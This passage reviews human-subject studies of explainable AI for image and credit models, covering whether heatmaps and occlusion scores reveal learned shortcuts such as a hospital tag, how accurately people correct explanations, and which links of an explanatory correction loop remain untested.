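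The researchers advise using heatmaps to confirm a suspicion. They recommend choosing images that contain the suspected feature and generating explanations for the class that feature is thought to predict. For the hospital tag, a user would cover the tag in images that have it and check whether the predicted probability of pneumonia changes. This works only if someone has already thought of the tag.

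### Information that people may not see

If people fail to find the shortcut, the explanations could lack the necessary information, or people could be unable to extract it. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to the 2022 study in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* by replacing the person with a trained classifier.

The researchers trained 200 networks to recognise simple shapes, 100 with a planted shortcut and 100 without. The shortcut was a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image. They then trained a second classifier, the detector, to predict from a single explanation whether it came from a network with the shortcut. They trained the detector on 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30. The Explainer Divergence Score is the detector's accuracy, so 0.5 is chance level.

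The idea comes from information theory. Let P and Q be the distributions of explanations from networks with and without the shortcut. The average loss of a perfect detector, in bits, would be

$$\ell = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P, Q)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Identical distributions therefore give a loss of one bit, the same as tossing a coin. Real detectors were usually too far from perfect for the formula to hold, so the researchers report accuracy instead.

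This kind of score has an obvious baseline, which the earlier measures lack. Cardozo and colleagues illustrate this with artificial heatmaps. On the cause-for-concern score, ideal heatmaps, which highlight the shortcut exactly when they should, got 0.991 and pure noise got 0.996. On the new score, the ideal heatmaps got 0.82 and the noise got 0.51.

The scores for real heatmaps, made with integrated gradients, were well above 0.5. The table separates the hardest images, which did not contain the shortcut or belong to the class it predicts.

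| Shortcut | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, hardest images | 3D scenes, all images | 3D scenes, hardest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

In the 3D scenes, the detector almost perfectly identified networks that had learned a shortcut, even from the heatmap of an image unrelated to the shortcut. The researchers saw no obvious sign of the shortcut in the maps. The detector also scored above 0.5 with lists of influential training images and extracted concepts, but on the 3D scenes it did much worse with these than with heatmaps.

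This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about the shortcut, and it doesn't contradict the results with people. But the detector is less useful in practice than it sounds, because it was trained on correctly labelled explanations from 70 networks with exactly the same shortcut, while a radiologist has one network and no labels. Engineers could build a detector for a shortcut they already suspect, but it would be simpler to add the suspected feature to some images and see whether the predictions change. Cardozo and colleagues tested no people, so the claim that people can't see the information rests on the researchers' own inspection of the maps. They also didn't test occlusion, which scores only a few dozen patches and so might contain less of this hidden information than a heatmap with a value for every pixel.

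### How accurately people correct an explanation

People who find a wrong explanation may still correct it inaccurately. Pesenti and colleagues studied how accurately people make such corrections by asking 713 participants to confirm or move the face boxes of their invented classifier. The researchers blurred the photographs heavily because the right answer would otherwise have been obvious. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the true face box the participant's final box covered.

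The first experiment had 359 participants and one session of 40 images. The second had 354 participants and two such sessions, and the table gives results from the later one.

| Images | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Difficult | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Classifier's box was right | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Classifier's box was wrong | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Pesenti and colleagues call the quality of the feedback generally satisfactory. A useful comparison is with a participant who confirms every box without looking. In the first experiment, 24 of the 40 boxes were exactly right, 8 covered a quarter of the face and 8 missed it completely. Confirming them all would have scored

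$$\frac{24 \times 1 + 8 \times 0.25 + 8 \times 0}{40} = 0.65$$

The real participants averaged about 0.76, so their corrections helped overall. But they scored 0.62 on the 20 difficult images, where confirming everything would also have scored 0.65 because the mix of right and wrong boxes was the same. Their corrections therefore made the explanations for those images slightly worse.

The damage came from people changing boxes that were already correct, as the third row of the table shows. Any score below 1 in that row means that people moved the classifier's box away from the face. On difficult images where the classifier's box was correct, the final box covered only 67% of the face on average. Some of this must be due to the six-second time limit. A radiologist would have more time, but some cases would remain ambiguous however long they looked. Allowing an answer such as "unclear" would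 help, because people could then leave an explanation alone without endorsing it.

#### Whether the order of the images matters

The main purpose of the study was to look for order effects, in which early impressions of a model change how people judge it later. Pesenti and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Mahsan Nourani and others that found substantial ones. People who first saw a system's correct outputs relied on it too much and made more mistakes themselves, while people who first saw its errors trusted it too little. Such effects would be a problem for explanatory interactive learning because the software sets the order of the cases, often starting with those that are hardest for the model.

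In the first experiment, all participants saw the same 40 images, and 60% of the classifier's boxes were correct. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed constant for a third. Average accuracy was 0.76, 0.76 and 0.75, respectively. The clearest order effect was on difficult images with a wrong box, where the group that saw most of the errors early followed the classifier slightly less. Their final boxes overlapped the classifier's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups. All three groups gave the classifier similar ratings for accuracy and trustworthiness.

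In the second experiment, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes in the first session were correct, depending on the group. After a pretend update to the model, everyone saw the same second session, in which 60% were correct. The first session had no effect on how much people agreed with the classifier in the second, and only a very small effect on their accuracy. The researchers suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed.

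The two sets of findings are compatible because the tasks were different. Nourani's participants chose which items to inspect and could not correct the system. Pesenti's could check each box against the photograph, so they had little reason to rely on how well the classifier had done earlier. People can't check by eye whether a heatmap is faithful to the model, so earlier impressions might influence them more. A cautious design would still shuffle the images, which takes no extra effort.

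### When the explanation is partly wrong

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) examines how much it matters to people if an explanation is somewhat unfaithful. Nobody knows exactly how faithful real explanations are, so Baer, Zhang and colleagues invented both the model and the explanations, which let them set the degree of correctness.

The 200 participants saw curves of 200 points that rose and fell at random, to which the researchers had added a peak or a valley 30 points long. The imaginary AI put curves with an added peak in class A and curves with an added valley in class B. Because the random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, people needed the heatmap to know where to look. For one group, the heatmap lay exactly on the added feature. For the others, the researchers shifted it by roughly 5, 9 or 14 points, so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it still overlapped with the feature.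 Each person predicted the AI's decision for 20 practice curves, with feedback after each one, and then for 20 test curves without feedback, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Test predictions that were right | People who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

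The difference between the 100% and 85% heatmaps could be chance. The drop at 70% was statistically significant, and the study detected no further drop after that. Baer and colleagues see this as a sign of a threshold between 100% and 70%. A threshold is possible, but the lack of a further drop is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Their test ruled out a further drop of 10 points between 70% and 55%. People with the 70% heatmap were only 4.4 points above guessing, so a drop of that size would have put them well below chance.

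Even a perfectly correct heatmap helped fewer than half of the people who saw it. Of those 51 people, 23 got at least 80% of the test curves right, while many of the others scored close to chance. Only 12 of the 23 could describe the rule, and the other 11 named the wrong pattern or none. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the coloured areas, not the curve underneath.

People were poor judges of whether they understood the AI. With the 100% heatmap, 59% agreed that they understood how it worked. That fell to 40% with the 70% heatmap and 37% with the 55% heatmap, but hardly any of them could predict the AI's decisions or describe its rule. Annotators may likewise feel confident that they understand a model when an occlusion map has misled them.

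The experiment deliberately removed prior knowledge, but radiologists have plenty of it. That knowledge could help them recognise a tag on a slightly displaced map, or lead them to accept an unfaithful map because it highlights the lungs. The errors of an occlusion score also differ from a small shift, because redundant tags disappear from the map altogether and missingness bias can highlight a region the model doesn't use.

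The most important limitation for correction is that the imaginary AI always followed the right rule. Baer and colleagues note that a model can learn a spurious pattern, in which case an accurate explanation of the model is wrong about the task. They suggest that a future study vary correctness about the model and correctness about the task separately. Every annotator in a correction loop works with a model that has learned a spurious pattern, a situation their experiment doesn't cover.

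### Reading too much into a correct score

A faithful explanation can still mislead people who draw conclusions it doesn't support. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Participants saw estimated Shapley values, a counterfactual (a change that would reverse the decision), and an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which plots the network's output as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. ICE curves are closely related to occlusion, which replaces a feature with a single value.

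Participants generally understood the information in an explanation, but when asked about something it left out, they often made up a plausible answer without noticing that the information was missing. Some treated the characteristics of an ICE curve as evidence of how important the feature was. Giving participants more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct these mistakes.

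The researchers then built a chatbot that first explains why the current explanation can't answer the question and then provides one that can. In an online study with 316 people, which used feature importances and ICE curves, the chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognise unsupported conclusions.

With occlusion, the unsupported conclusion people are most likely to draw is that a score of zero means the model ignores the feature. This is wrong if the feature is one of two redundant tags. The finding about additional explanations suggests that adding a second map may not prevent this mistake. The screen should probably have a note next to the score explaining that hiding one region can't rule out that the model relies on that region together with another.

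### Which links have been tested with people

The table lists the links of the correction loop that involve a person, with the main evidence for each.

| Link | Studies with people | Explanation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a shortcut | Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 and 2022 | Gradient heatmaps, concepts, influential images |
| Understanding what the model does | Baer and colleagues | Invented heatmaps |
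| Marking the right place | Pesenti and colleagues | Invented boxes |
| Retraining on people's marks | Ribeiro and colleagues; Enouen and Galhotra | LIME; concepts |
| Trusting the model during or after feedback | Honeycutt and colleagues | Simulated boxes, lists of words |

The experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which crowd workers struck out irrelevant words, comes closest to testing the whole loop from explanation to corrected model, because it used real people, real explanations from a masking method and test data from a different source. However, it predates the controls with random marks, and striking out a word like "Posting" is easier than judging a region of an X-ray. The CBDebug sessions also retrained models on people's marks, but the six students marked concepts, and their instructions warned them about shortcuts.

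None of these studies gave people occlusion scores, let them mark features without a hint about the shortcut, and then measured the retrained model on data where the shortcut no longer works. There is also no direct evidence on how an unfaithful score affects the final model when a person chooses which features to mark. An annotator might recognise a false alarm and ignore it, or might mark a healthy part of the lung because the occlusion map is bright there.

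Another gap is how well people correct a model over repeated rounds. If a model stops relying on the hospital tag and starts relying on the scanner's text, the annotator has to notice the change in the next round. Participants in Pesenti and colleagues' study went through two rounds, but the update between them was fictitious, so there was no new shortcut to find.
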